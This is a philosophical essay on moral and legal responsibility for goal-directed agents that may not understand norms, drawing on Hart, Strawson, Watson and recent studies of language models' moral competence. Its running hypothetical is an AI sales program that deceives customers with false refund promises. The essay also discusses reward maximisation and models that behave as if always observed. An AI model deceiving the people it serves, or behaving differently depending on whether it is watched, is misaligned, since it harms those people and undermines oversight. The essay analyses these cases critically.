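# Moral and legal responsibility for goal-directed agents that do not understand norms

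## Goal-directed agents and the kinds of responsibility

An agent is morally responsible for an act when others can fairly praise or blame it for that act. It is legally responsible when a court may punish it or order it to pay. Most accounts of either kind of responsibility assume that the agent can understand norms, the moral and legal standards for what it must, may or must not do. Yet some agents pursue goals well and seem unable to grasp that anything is forbidden. Writers have said this of small children, people with severe psychopathy, companies and computer programs. Whether anyone can blame such an agent, and who should answer for it if not, depends first on what an agent is and which kind of responsibility is meant.

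### Agents and moral agents

A goal-directed agent is anything that represents its situation, has goals and selects actions that serve them, whether or not it is conscious. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper (Chai and Railton 2025), divides this ability into seven capacities. The agent represents its surroundings, its own state and its possible actions. It has goals and devotes resources to them. It assigns an expected value to each available action, chooses on that basis, and plans sequences of actions over time. It learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened, and it does all this largely without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, and an agent can be strong in some and weak in others, so agents cannot be ranked on a single scale.

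A thermostat is near the bottom on every count. It can only register the temperature and turn the heating on or off. Chai and Railton say that a similar device, a motion-sensitive light switch, has agency only in the most minimal sense. They attribute more agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts itself when dust builds up. The best explanation of its movements is that it uses information and energy to get a task done, which is not true of a grain of sand in a current.

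A dog has a far greater capacity for goal-directed behaviour. It remembers where the food is, waits until the kitchen is empty and tries another cupboard if the first one is shut. A company has an even greater capacity, at least for planning. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. A company's accounts record its position, it has targets, and its board chooses between plans, sometimes settling on one that no director would have picked alone.

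Pursuing goals does not make any of these a moral agent, that is, an agent that can be morally responsible for what it does. In this sense, most murderers are moral agents. Nobody seriously blames a thermostat for a cold house. People do scold dogs, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, philosophers generally take non-human animals and very young children to lack the powers that moral responsibility requires. Getting better at achieving its goals would not give an animal these powers. A cleverer dog might steal more food, but it would be no more morally responsible for doing so. Chai and Railton's scheme fits this well. It puts the ability to regulate oneself by norms outside the seven capacities, in a further group with self-reflection and communication, so a system could have all seven and still lack that ability.

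Whether a company is a moral agent is disputed. Unlike a dog, a company has directors who can meet and ask whether a plan is lawful or decent. If a company is a moral agent, it is one because of this kind of deliberation, not because it is good at hitting sales targets.

### Hart's four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer reproduces in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always held the winter storms responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, a civil court held him legally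 responsible for the loss of life and property, and he was morally responsible for many deaths.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding of Hart's four senses. Storms, animals and omissions can all have it, but it does not imply blame. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Hart used "position" loosely enough to include two friends on a mountaineering trip, one in charge of the food and the other of the maps. He left out small one-off orders, such as telling a soldier to pick up a piece of litter. Boxer would widen the category further by treating moral agency itself as a role that lasts for an adult's whole life and covers the person's own conduct.

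Liability responsibility means being open to punishment, a compensation claim or moral blame for something. Capacity responsibility is what the doctors said the captain had. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces the idea behind it back at least to Aristotle and identifies two conditions: the person can understand the considerations relevant to the action, and can direct their own behaviour.

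Something can easily be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A shop might put a program in charge of refunds, and the program might cause customers to lose money. The program then has a role, in a loose sense, and is a cause of the loss. These facts don't settle whether it has the capacities that Lacey describes or whether anyone may blame it.

### Attributability and accountability

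In a 1996 paper, the American philosopher Gary Watson divided moral responsibility further, into attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own aims or character. Such an act, as Levy puts it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, shows who the person is and where she stands on questions of value. An agent is accountable for an act when others may fairly demand an answer for it, or blame or punish the agent.

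Watson was replying to Susan Wolf, who had argued that tracing a bad act to a person's real self is a superficial kind of assessment, particularly when a terrible childhood produced that self. Watson disagreed, since people care a great deal about what others value. But he agreed that holding someone to account takes more, because it involves demands and the threat of unpleasant treatment, which raise a question of fairness. If a man's squalid upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to develop respect for the standards he breaks, his cruelty is still his own and shows something about him, but that doesn't settle whether it is fair to make him suffer for it.

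Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the division. She argues that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, answerability, which means being open in principle to a demand to justify oneself. It makes sense to ask a woman to justify her contempt for a colleague, because contempt reflects a judgement about him, but not to ask her to justify her height. Smith's opponent, David Shoemaker, counts three kinds of responsibility. He gives the example of a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker says that her love belongs to her but rests on no reasons she could defend. Smith replies that their shared history does give the mother reasons, but admits that she sees no rational way to settle the disagreement.

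The dispute between Watson and Smith affects how we judge agents that do not understand norms. Watson's scheme allows a split verdict, in which the act expresses the agent's aims but nobody may fairly punish the agent for it. On Smith's view, responsibility depends entirely on whether it makes sense to ask the agent for a justification. Watson's vocabulary is the more useful starting point because it lets us state the split verdict without assuming that it is ever correct.

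### Resenting an agent and managing it

The most influential account of what it means in practice to treat someone as accountable comes from Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Suppose someone treads on my hand. It may hurt just as much if he slipped while trying to help me as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt would normally make me resent him. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. They are responses to what philosophers now call quality of will, the regard or disregard for others that an action expresses, and they rest on a demand that other people show us some reasonable degree of goodwill.

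We may stop resenting someone for two different reasons. Pleas such as "He didn't mean to" or "He was pushed" concern a single injury. They show that the person did not lack goodwill this time, but we still regard him as fully responsible and expect goodwill from him. A plea such as "He's only a child" changes our view of the agent himself, by showing that he is not a fit target of blame at all. Watson later called the first kind of plea an excuse and the second an exemption, and his terms are still used.

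A justification differs from an excuse or an exemption because it denies that the act was wrong. A trader who withholds a refund from a customer who never paid has a justification. If the bank lost the payment through no fault of hers, she has an excuse. If she is five years old, she has an exemption. Some writers use "excuse" more broadly. Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, counts insanity as an excuse, whereas Watson would call it an exemption.

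Strawson calls the stance we take towards exempt agents the objective attitude. We see the agent as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained", or perhaps simply avoided. The attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. Strawson says that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we can fight or negotiate with him, but we cannot quarrel or reason with him.

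However, the attitude is not a reliable test of who is exempt from responsibility. Strawson points out that we can also take it toward ordinary adults for a while, as a matter of policy, out of curiosity, or to escape the strain of dealing with them, and they remain responsible when we do. His critics have worried that if being responsible just is being the sort of thing that a community resents, it is hard to see how the community could ever be wrong. If a village came to resent its vending machines, for example, the machines would be responsible. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace replies that our practices already contain a commitment to fairness, and that we can criticise particular cases of blame by that standard.

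Brink's version of the fairness standard requires that a person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. This means both freedom from undue interference by others, such as threats, and normative competence, the capacity to recognise norms and govern one's conduct by them. Failing to use this capacity does not excuse someone who has it. Otherwise every wrongdoer would be excused, since doing wrong is a failure to use it. The capacity also need not be perfect. A competent agent regularly, but not always, recognises good reasons and acts on them. A lack of normative competence might therefore excuse a person who could not have recognised a rule, but not one who knew the rule and ignored it.

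### The legal vocabulary

Lawyers have their own terms for much of this. In a criminal case, the state usually prosecutes, and the result may be punishment. In a civil case, an injured party sues, most often for compensation. One event can lead to both kinds of case, as it did for Hart's captain.

Serious crimes normally require mens rea, a mental element that the prosecution must prove alongside the act. The main grades of fault range from intention down to negligence, and below them is strict liability, which requires no fault. Legal systems define these categories slightly differently, but they are roughly as follows.

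| Term | Meaning | A trader who promises refunds and does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | She aims at the result | She makes the promise in order to keep the money |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain of the result, whether or not she wants it | She wants to calm the customers and knows that the account is empty |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it | She suspects that the money will run out and promises anyway |
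| Negligence | She takes less care than a reasonable person would, perhaps without noticing the risk | She never looks at the account |
| Strict liability | She is liable whatever her state of mind | She owes the refund even if her bank failed without warning |

Negligence is the contested grade of fault because a negligent person may not have had the danger in mind. Greenberg notes in *What Does It Say About Me?* that sceptics mostly object to making negligence a crime, though some also object to civil liability for it. Hart defended holding people responsible for negligence on the ground that the careless person had the capacity to do what the law required.

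The four grades of fault, from intention to negligence, depend on what the trader aimed at, what she knew or suspected, or how much care she took. Strict liability applies regardless of these. As defined, none of the five terms depends on whether she understands that keeping the money is wrong, so a person could intend every part of the scheme without knowing it was wrong.

### The refund case

In a hypothetical case, a designer builds a program that sells goods online and gives it 5,000 pounds. The program pays for its own servers out of what it earns. Its only instruction is to stay solvent and grow, and nothing in its design refers to honesty or the law. Some customers complain and ask for refunds. The program has learned that promising a refund ends most complaints at no cost, while paying one lowers its balance. So it promises refunds and keeps the money.

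The program is a goal-directed agent by the definition above. It tracks its balance, predicts what its messages will do and picks those that serve its goal. It did not choose that goal. Chai and Railton observe that humans still specify most of the goals of AI systems, while the systems are free to choose sub-goals and plans. The false promises are part of the plan the program chose.

Four other agents do the same thing. A five-year-old selling lemonade promises to give back a coin and keeps it. A person with severe psychopathy runs a small shop, charms the customers who complain and never repays them. Brink describes people with psychopathy as typically alert, intelligent and without remorse. He adds that the criminal law does not accept the condition as an excuse, although several scholars think it damages normative competence badly enough to be one. A manager knows that refunds are owed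 and does not care. Finally, in a company, the complaints team promises refunds to close tickets, the finance team holds back payments to meet a cash target, and nobody decides to cheat the customers.

Each of the five agents keeps money that it promised to return. For each one, we can ask whether anyone can hold it to account or only manage it, whether it fails to understand the norm or understands and disregards it, and what the designers are responsible for. The manager plainly disregards the norm, and the program is the most likely not to understand it, but the others are harder to place. The question about designers is most pressing for the program, because somebody chose to build an agent with a reason to grow and no reason to pay people back.

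## What it takes to understand a norm

The refund program keeps money it promised to return, and it seems odd to say the program understands that it shouldn't. Saying exactly what the program lacks is harder, because people use "understand" for several abilities, and an agent can have some without the others.

### Five grades of understanding

One example of a norm is that traders must pay the refunds they promise. An agent could be said to understand this norm in at least five ways, which range roughly from least to most demanding.

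- Conformity: the agent behaves as the norm requires. A till that returns the money whenever someone scans a valid slip pays every refund, and nobody thinks that the till understands anything.
- Prediction: the agent knows what happens to those who break the norm. A trader pays because unpaid customers complain to her bank, and the bank closes accounts.
- Application: the agent can apply the norm to cases it has not met before. A new assistant has only learned to refund faulty kettles. He works out for himself that the shop also owes money to a customer whose kettle never arrived, but not to one who smashed hers.
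- Acceptance: the agent treats the norm as a reason for acting. A trader notices that a customer has forgotten about her refund, and sends it anyway.
- Explanation: the agent grasps why the norm holds. The trader sees that the customer stopped complaining because she trusted the promise, and that keeping the money would exploit that trust.

Normative understanding means grasping a norm as a reason and not only as a warning, so it begins with acceptance. But not every agent reaches the grades of understanding in the same order. A skilled fraudster may apply the norm better than an honest child, because he needs to know exactly what his victims think he owes them. The child may accept that she must give the coin back without being able to say why.

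### The bad man and the internal point of view

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else should look at it as a bad man does. The bad man does not care about his neighbours' ethical rules, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. To him, a legal duty is only a forecast of what the courts will do. He sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. Even his duty to keep a contract is only the prospect of paying damages if he breaks it.

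Suppose the bad man owes a customer a 40-pound refund. If one unpaid customer in 20 sues, and the court makes him pay 100 pounds each time, keeping the money costs him 5 pounds on average, so he keeps it. If half of them sue, keeping it costs him 50 pounds on average, so he pays the refund. He understands the courts perfectly well in both cases, but the customer's right to the refund plays no part in either decision.

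Holmes meant this as advice to lawyers, not as a way to live. He called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life" and asked his audience to ignore morality only while they learned what lawyers need to know. The advice is sensible, since clients pay lawyers to predict what courts will do, but it works less well as an account of what a duty is.

H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that someone can predict how people will behave under a rule without understanding the rule. Someone who watches a traffic light for long enough can predict that cars will stop when it turns red, but he misses something if he does not see that drivers treat red as a signal to stop. Hart called the drivers' perspective the internal point of view. People who take it use a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for criticising others. They regard a breach as a reason for criticism,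 whereas an outside observer sees it only as a sign that criticism is likely to follow.

Hart had further objections to the prediction theory. A judge who asks what the law requires is not predicting her own ruling. We can also say that a man had a duty to pay even though he had fled the country and no court would reach him. And Hart asked why theorists should care more about the bad man than about the puzzled man, who is willing to do what the law requires if told what it is.

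Taking the internal point of view means accepting a rule, but Hart allowed that people can accept rules out of habit, from long-term self-interest, or because they want to do as others do. They need not think the rules morally good or know what justifies them.

Holmes and Hart together imply that penalties would not be enough to make the refund program understand a norm. Its designer could subtract a fine from its balance each time a customer won a case against it. If the fines were large and frequent enough, the program would start paying refunds. But it would then only be a competent version of Holmes's bad man, and would stop paying refunds when enforcement lapsed.

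### Recognising reasons and knowing why

An agent can fail to act on a reason because it does not recognise the reason, or because it does but isn't moved by it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), call the ability to recognise reasons receptivity and the ability to act on them reactivity. They hold that moral responsibility requires much more receptivity than reactivity.

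A receptive agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and some of them must be moral reasons. If a man thinks 1,000 pounds is too much for a theatre ticket but 2,000 pounds is fine, we would doubt that he understands how cost counts against buying something. An agent is reactive if there is even one possible case in which it has good reason to act differently and does so for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza argue that an agent who can react to one reason can react to any.

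The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the case of an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it caught fire, but not for his daughter's wedding next door. The man would react to one very strong reason, but it is far from clear that he could react to the wedding. Brink's standard, which requires a competent agent to regularly recognise good reasons and act on them, handles this case better. Under either standard, the requirement of moral receptivity excludes an agent who notices only penalties. The refund program's choices change when its costs change, but whether a customer is owed money affects those choices only if her complaint will cost it something.

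*Responsibility and Control* leaves open how much an agent must know about why a reason is a reason. In a 2009 paper on moral testimony, Alison Hills separates moral knowledge from moral understanding. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat, but she believes a reliable friend who tells her that eating it is wrong. If the friend is right, Hills says, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. To understand why, she would have to be able to follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She would also have to be able to draw the moral conclusion from the reasons for it, both in this case and in similar cases where the reasons differ a little.

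Hills thinks moral understanding matters because acting well includes acting for the reasons that make the act right. That seems true of admirable people, but it would be too strict as a condition for blame. Many adults would struggle to explain what is wrong with breaking a promise, and a trader's inability to explain why his conduct was wrong seems a poor reason to excuse him. Accepting a norm, or at least being able to accept it, is a more plausible minimum.

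### Does understanding need feeling?

One argument that understanding a norm requires feeling comes from psychopathy. A person with severe psychopathy can state the rules correctly and predict the punishment for breaking them. But he seems not to treat other people's suffering as a reason to stop, and he lacks guilt and much of ordinary empathy. If he doesn't treat suffering as a reason because he lacks these feelings, then people need feeling to understand a rule as more than a warning of punishment.

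Some experimenters dispute this description, and even if it is accurate, the conclusion does not follow directly. People with psychopathy often neglect their own long-term interests too, so they may have trouble with reasons in general, not just moral ones. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that many autistic people have difficulty with empathy but still care a great deal about doing right. Psychologists have since questioned how far autism reduces concern for others, as opposed to the ability to infer what they think and feel. Feeling might also be necessary for learning norms but not for following them. For example, a woman numb with depression can send a refund because she owes it, even if she feels nothing when she sends it.

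Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes a broader claim about machines. A moral zombie would act just as human moral agents do, giving to charity or betraying friends, but would feel nothing. Véliz accepts that we can conceive of such creatures, and that they could do good and harm, as hurricanes can. She denies that they would be moral agents, because they would lack sentience, by which she means the ability to feel pleasure or pain.

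Véliz argues that to understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent must know from experience what pain is like. She also argues that an agent that feels nothing cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons. At most, its "values" are items on a list with numbers attached. If a robot offers to carry a stranger's shopping, it does so because the stranger's aching arms trigger an instruction, not because they give it a reason to help. Véliz says that we cannot persuade an algorithm, only programme it one way or another. Other philosophers have allowed for machines that identify ethical problems and work out what to do without being conscious, but she thinks no such machine is possible.

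The remark about persuasion now looks weak, because a language model often does change its behaviour when a user gives it a good reason, though it may also do so when the reason is bad. The claim about pain is stronger but limited. A male midwife has never given birth, but he can understand why a woman in labour wants pain relief. Véliz could answer that he has felt other pains and can extrapolate from them. So her argument is most convincing for a being that has never felt anything, and for norms against causing suffering. It is less obvious that someone must have suffered to understand that a customer is entitled to her money.

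The main disagreement is over whether a system must have feelings to value something. On a functional view, a system values honesty if it gives honesty weight in decisions, notices threats to it and defends it when challenged, and it might do all this without feeling anything. Véliz would say that such a system only imitates valuing. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept. We can judge the refund program without settling the matter, because it gives no weight to its customers' claims and so doesn't value them on either view.

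### Can norms govern a system that maximises a score?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, sets consciousness aside and argues from how engineers build machines. The argument concerns language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their rankings as a single number, the reward. Training then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn more reward. Sarma's argument runs as follows:

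1. Norms govern a system only if it has some limits that it never trades against other values, and can stop when it is about to cross one.
2. Systems trained in this way maximise a single score, so they trade every value against the others and have no means of stopping.
3. Therefore norms cannot govern these systems, however capable they become.

The first premise relies on a distinction between rules and norms. "Do not output X" is a rule. A norm such as "do not assert what you lack evidence for" applies to endless new situations, and Sarma thinks no finite list of rules can replace it. The ability to stop must also work without inference, because a faulty system cannot reliably infer that it is faulty, and a monitor that made this inference would need another monitor to check it, and so on. Sarma compares the necessary mechanism to the alarm of a pilot whose instruments contradict each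 other, and who stops trusting them because continuing is impermissible rather than because stopping scores higher.

This premise sets too high a standard for understanding a norm. Most norms that people understand sometimes give way to others. A trader who misses a refund deadline because she is driving an injured child to hospital still understands promises. Sarma requires only that some limits be absolute, but it is unclear why an agent without absolute limits would understand no norms. People also often stop because of an inference, as when a trader works out halfway through a sale that the goods must be stolen. The regress shows only that monitors can fail. Auditors also make mistakes, but they still catch some frauds.

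Sarma supports the second premise by pointing out that the training method works by increasing a single number, so it has to put accuracy, politeness and safety on one scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.

A large penalty can prevent some of these trades. Suppose an act's score is *u* − 1,000*v*, where *u* is its benefit, between 0 and 100, and *v* is 1 if the act crosses a limit and 0 if it doesn't. No forbidden act can score more than −900, so the system will never knowingly choose one while a permitted act is available. The penalty deters less when the system is unsure whether an act crosses the limit. An act with a 5% chance of crossing it loses only 50 points on average, so the system will take that chance for an extra benefit of 60. But people take such chances too, since anyone who drives to work accepts a small risk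 of killing somebody.

Sarma rejects penalties because they leave the agent maximising, and a maximiser treats a prohibition only as a very large loss to weigh against possible gains. This is Holmes's point about fines and taxes again. Sarma seems right about this, since an agent that avoids fraud only because fraud is penalised has not accepted the norm against it.

It is harder to say whether a trained language model maximises anything when it runs. Training changes the model's internal settings in whatever direction raises the reward, but the model normally computes no reward when someone uses it. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure picks one. Sarma treats picking the most likely text as a kind of maximisation, but a probability is not a measure of value. A model that gives a refusal a probability of 99% is very likely to refuse, which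 does not mean that it values refusing. Some systems use a reward model to choose between drafts, and Sarma's description fits them better. A network might also learn in training to plan towards some goal of its own. Researchers would have to examine the network to find out, because the training method alone does not show whether this has happened.

Sarma considers whether the argument would also exclude humans, since they optimise for money and status and evolution selected them for reproductive success. Sarma replies that natural selection produced "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers". Human brains do not calculate fitness from moment to moment. They use mechanisms that evolved through selection, including some that can override an urge. An executive who pursues earnings could therefore stop at a moral limit, even if she doesn't.

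This is a good reply, but it also undermines the second premise. If selection for fitness can produce a creature that does not maximise fitness, then training for reward can produce a model that does not maximise reward. Sarma would need independent evidence that models lack the overriding mechanisms humans have, and cites the models' flattery, invented facts and unfaithful reasoning. But people also flatter and invent things. Sarma attributes the human failures to not using a capacity and the machine failures to lacking it, while conceding that outside observation cannot conclusively establish that the capacity is present.

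A designer could also try fixed constraints, such as a filter that blocks any promise of a refund unless the program has set the money aside. Sarma answers that a filter manages the system from outside and that it blocks only what is on its list. The second point is right, since this filter would not stop the program from selling kettles it doesn't have. The first point depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A company whose legal department can veto its sales department is still governed by norms, even though the veto comes from another office. Sarma allows that an institution could qualify as an agent, and leaves open whether a machine that combined an optimiser with other parts might too.

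So the argument is sound for the refund program, which compares expected balances each time it acts and has no limits. It does not prove that trained language models work the same way.

### Testing language models for moral competence

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no behavioural test could show that a machine has normative standing, because standing is a position among people who challenge each other's claims and bear the consequences. That may be true of accountability, but it is less plausible for understanding, since a community can refuse to listen to someone who understands its norms.

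Most researchers think experiments can provide some evidence of whether an agent understands a norm, but not if they only count acceptable answers. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this distinction adapts Chomsky's contrast between a speaker's knowledge of a language and her use of it.

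Haas and colleagues name three obstacles to testing moral competence. A model may have seen the standard dilemmas and their answers in training, so a correct answer could be an imitation of moral reasoning. Moral questions depend on many considerations. Moral standards also differ between cultures, so there may be no single correct answer. Haas and colleagues propose new, deliberately awkward questions with details that testers can swap. For example, a competent model should judge a lie to one's spouse more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Monday. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that he does not think current systems have moral competence, though future ones might.

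Earlier studies had found models that reacted to the wrong things. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's judgement. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticised tests that highlight the morally important facts for the model. Its own method also scores whether the model can find those facts, weigh them and recognise when it needs more information. Models did well under favourable conditions but had trouble picking out the relevant facts among irrelevant detail.

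The most detailed recent test is *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), which gave nine language models three simulated jobs, each with a dilemma that has two defensible answers. In one job, the model watches for chemical leaks and must decide whether to intervene before a legal review. In another, it may recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it can answer a customer's question about data privacy or just send a link to the policy. The study presented each dilemma in five wordings with the same facts, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times.

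They did not score which answer the model chose. They measured stability across wordings (*S*), whether the answers moved in a consistent direction as the stakes rose (*M*), and decisiveness, meaning that the model did not choose as if by tossing a coin (*D*). In further runs they added facts that made one option both authorised and preferable for everyone, and measured how often the model took it (*P*). The overall score is

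*C* = (*S* × *M* × *D* × *P*)^(1/4),

with a negative *P* counted as zero, so complete failure on one measure brings the total to zero.

No model did well on all three jobs. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the privacy question. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model chose an option by more than 50 percentage points in at least one dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest shift, at 99 points. Yet it recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it was cheap and 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's monthly pension, so it was responding to something relevant.

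These results count against the view that good answers show a settled grasp of norms, but they don't show that the models have no grasp of them. The study had no human comparison group, and people's judgements also vary with wording. Normative competence, as Brink describes it, must be regular but need not be perfect.

A high score would not prove understanding either. A refund program that always kept the money would get full marks for stability, direction and decisiveness. It would still score zero overall, because it would be right in only half the runs with a clear answer, making *P* zero. If one added line of code made it pay whenever an authorised message said to pay, the program would score a perfect 1 without understanding any more than before. Libert and colleagues call their conditions a floor that a system must reach before anyone can align it with particular values, not a full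 test of moral competence.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think pessimists have underrated the models. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should mention. Models' free-form answers had covered only about 60–75% of the checklists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists too, those from three leading models captured 84–89% of the philosophers' points on 100 cases. They also found that 44% of the human checklists broke the benchmark's own requirement that they be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average.

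This is good evidence that the original test underestimated what models know. However, a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, captured 81% of the philosophers' points but scored only 54% for its free-form answers. Listing the usual considerations may therefore be fairly easy for any model trained on enough human writing. This skill belongs with application, and perhaps with some of Hills's abilities to explain, but a fraudster could also list the considerations very well. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) accordingly lists moral judgement separately from moral motivation, which it measures by whether a model's conduct matches its stated principles under pressure.

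A test for acceptance would instead keep the norm and the stakes fixed and change only the chance that anyone finds out. Holmes's bad man would behave differently as that chance changed, but the trader who sends a forgotten refund would not. Libert and colleagues varied the wording, the stakes and the clarity of the right answer, but not the chance of discovery. A test that varied it could still fail with a model that treats every scenario as a test, because the model would act as if observed however low the stated chance of discovery.

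## Not understanding a norm and disregarding one

Suppose the law gives traders 14 days to pay a refund, and on the fifteenth day a trader has still not paid a customer. The customer's loss is the same whatever the trader's state of mind. The trader may be unable to see the customer's claim as a reason to act, may never have heard of the rule, or may know the rule and not care. Only some of these possibilities amount to disregard, which means acting against a norm that one understands, or could readily have understood, because one gives it too little weight.

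### Seven states behind one late refund

| State | Why the refund is late | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | She cannot treat a customer's claim as a reason | Explanation changes what she says but never what she counts as a reason, in this case or any other |
| Ignorance | She has never heard of the 14-day rule | She pays once someone tells her, without any threat |
| Mistake | She thinks the 14 days start when she inspects the goods | She explains her reading openly, and follows it even when it costs her money |
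| Avoidance | She suspects that there is a rule and takes care not to look it up | She left easy questions unasked, but only where she would have disliked the answer |
| Weakness of will | She thinks she ought to pay today, and spends the money on something else | She regrets it and takes steps to stop herself doing it again |
| Indifference | She knows that she owes the money, and this doesn't matter to her | She pays when someone presses her and not otherwise, with no regret |
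| Defiance | She rejects the rule and refuses to obey it | She goes on refusing even when a penalty is certain, and often says why |

Ignorance is the easiest of these to test for, since someone can tell the trader the rule and see whether she pays. But Finlay (2011) points out in *The Selves and the Shoemaker* that there is more than one thing to be ignorant of. One man might not realise that a woman has not consented to what he is doing. Another might know that she has not consented but not realise that this is a reason to stop. Telling the first man would correct his mistake, but the second already knows, and if no amount of explanation helps him, he may be unable to grasp the norm at all.

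A trader who avoids finding out what a rule says counts as disregarding it, even if she can truthfully say that she didn't know it, because she could readily have learned it. The best evidence of avoidance is what she did look up. If she reads every letter from her suppliers on the day it arrives but leaves those from the consumer protection office unopened for a year, she probably has some idea what they say. A trader who leaves all her post unopened may only be disorganised.

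Weakness of will and indifference are also easy to confuse, because both traders know that they owe the money. Only the weak-willed trader cares that she owes it, though not enough to pay. Regret suggests weakness, although anyone can fake it. It would be more convincing if she gave something up, for example by putting refund money into an account that she can't easily draw on.

A person can defy a norm without disregarding it. A shopkeeper who openly serves customers whom a racist law requires her to turn away understands that law completely and gives it as much weight as it deserves. A trader who withholds refunds because she thinks consumer law insults honest businesses is also defiant, but she gives her customers' claims too little weight.

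### Varying the chance of getting caught

Penalties offer a way to test for some of these states. Suppose that breaking a rule gains a trader 2,000 pounds and the fine is 10,000 pounds. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 pounds. Breaking the rule is then worth 1,500 pounds on average, so an agent that only calculates will break it. At 25%, the expected fine is 2,500 pounds and breaking the rule loses 500 pounds on average, so the same agent complies. It switches at 20%, where the expected fine equals the gain, or at about 17% if the court also takes back the 2,000 pounds.

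A trader who accepts the rule complies whether the chance of being caught is 5% or 25%. A trader who has never heard of the rule breaks it in both cases, as does one defiant enough to accept the fine. A weak-willed trader may respond more to how badly she wants the money that day than to the odds. Observing an agent only at 25% would not distinguish the calculating trader from the one who accepts the rule, because both would comply.

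Most people are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a trader dislikes cheating enough that she would need 1,000 pounds to make up for it. She breaks the rule only if the 2,000 pounds exceeds the expected fine plus this 1,000, so she switches at a 10% chance of detection instead of 20%. But a pure calculator who fears large losses might also switch at 10%. To tell them apart, we would have to remove the risk. With no chance of detection, the calculator would take any gain, while the trader who dislikes cheating would turn down anything under 1,000 pounds.

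Concealment is weaker evidence that an agent understands a norm than it seems. A trader who alters her accounts before an inspection knows that the inspector would object to the real ones and probably knows the penalty, so she is unlikely to be ignorant of the rule. But she need not see anything wrong with what she did, any more than a dog does when it waits for an empty kitchen before stealing food. People also hide things that aren't wrong, such as a banned book or a plan to change jobs. Hiding something shows that the agent expects a bad reaction, and so would Holmes's bad man, who cares only about avoiding the penalty.

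Sending a refund that the customer has forgotten is better evidence of understanding a norm than behavior that fear of punishment could explain. Breaking a rule openly doesn't prove ignorance of it, because defiant people often break rules openly.

### Does psychopathy involve a real incapacity?

People with severe psychopathy are the standard example of adults who know the rules but may be unable to grasp them as reasons. Most of the research uses Robert Hare's revised checklist, in which a trained clinician scores each of 20 traits from 0 to 2 using interviews and records. The usual threshold for a diagnosis is 30 out of 40 in North America, and often 25 in Europe.

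The evidence for an incapacity began with a task that psychologists had designed for children, who judge whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but that hitting would not. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals and ten other patients. The psychopathic group did not reliably distinguish rules that depend on authority from rules that don't, and mentioned harm to victims less often when explaining why acts were wrong. Blair suggested that they lacked empathy and so saw all rules as mere conventions.

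The pattern of errors does not fit this explanation very well. If the patients saw every rule as a mere convention, they should have said that hitting was fine with the teacher's permission. Instead they said that nearly everything was wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of release. But Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that the same answers could mean that these patients regard all norms as moral.

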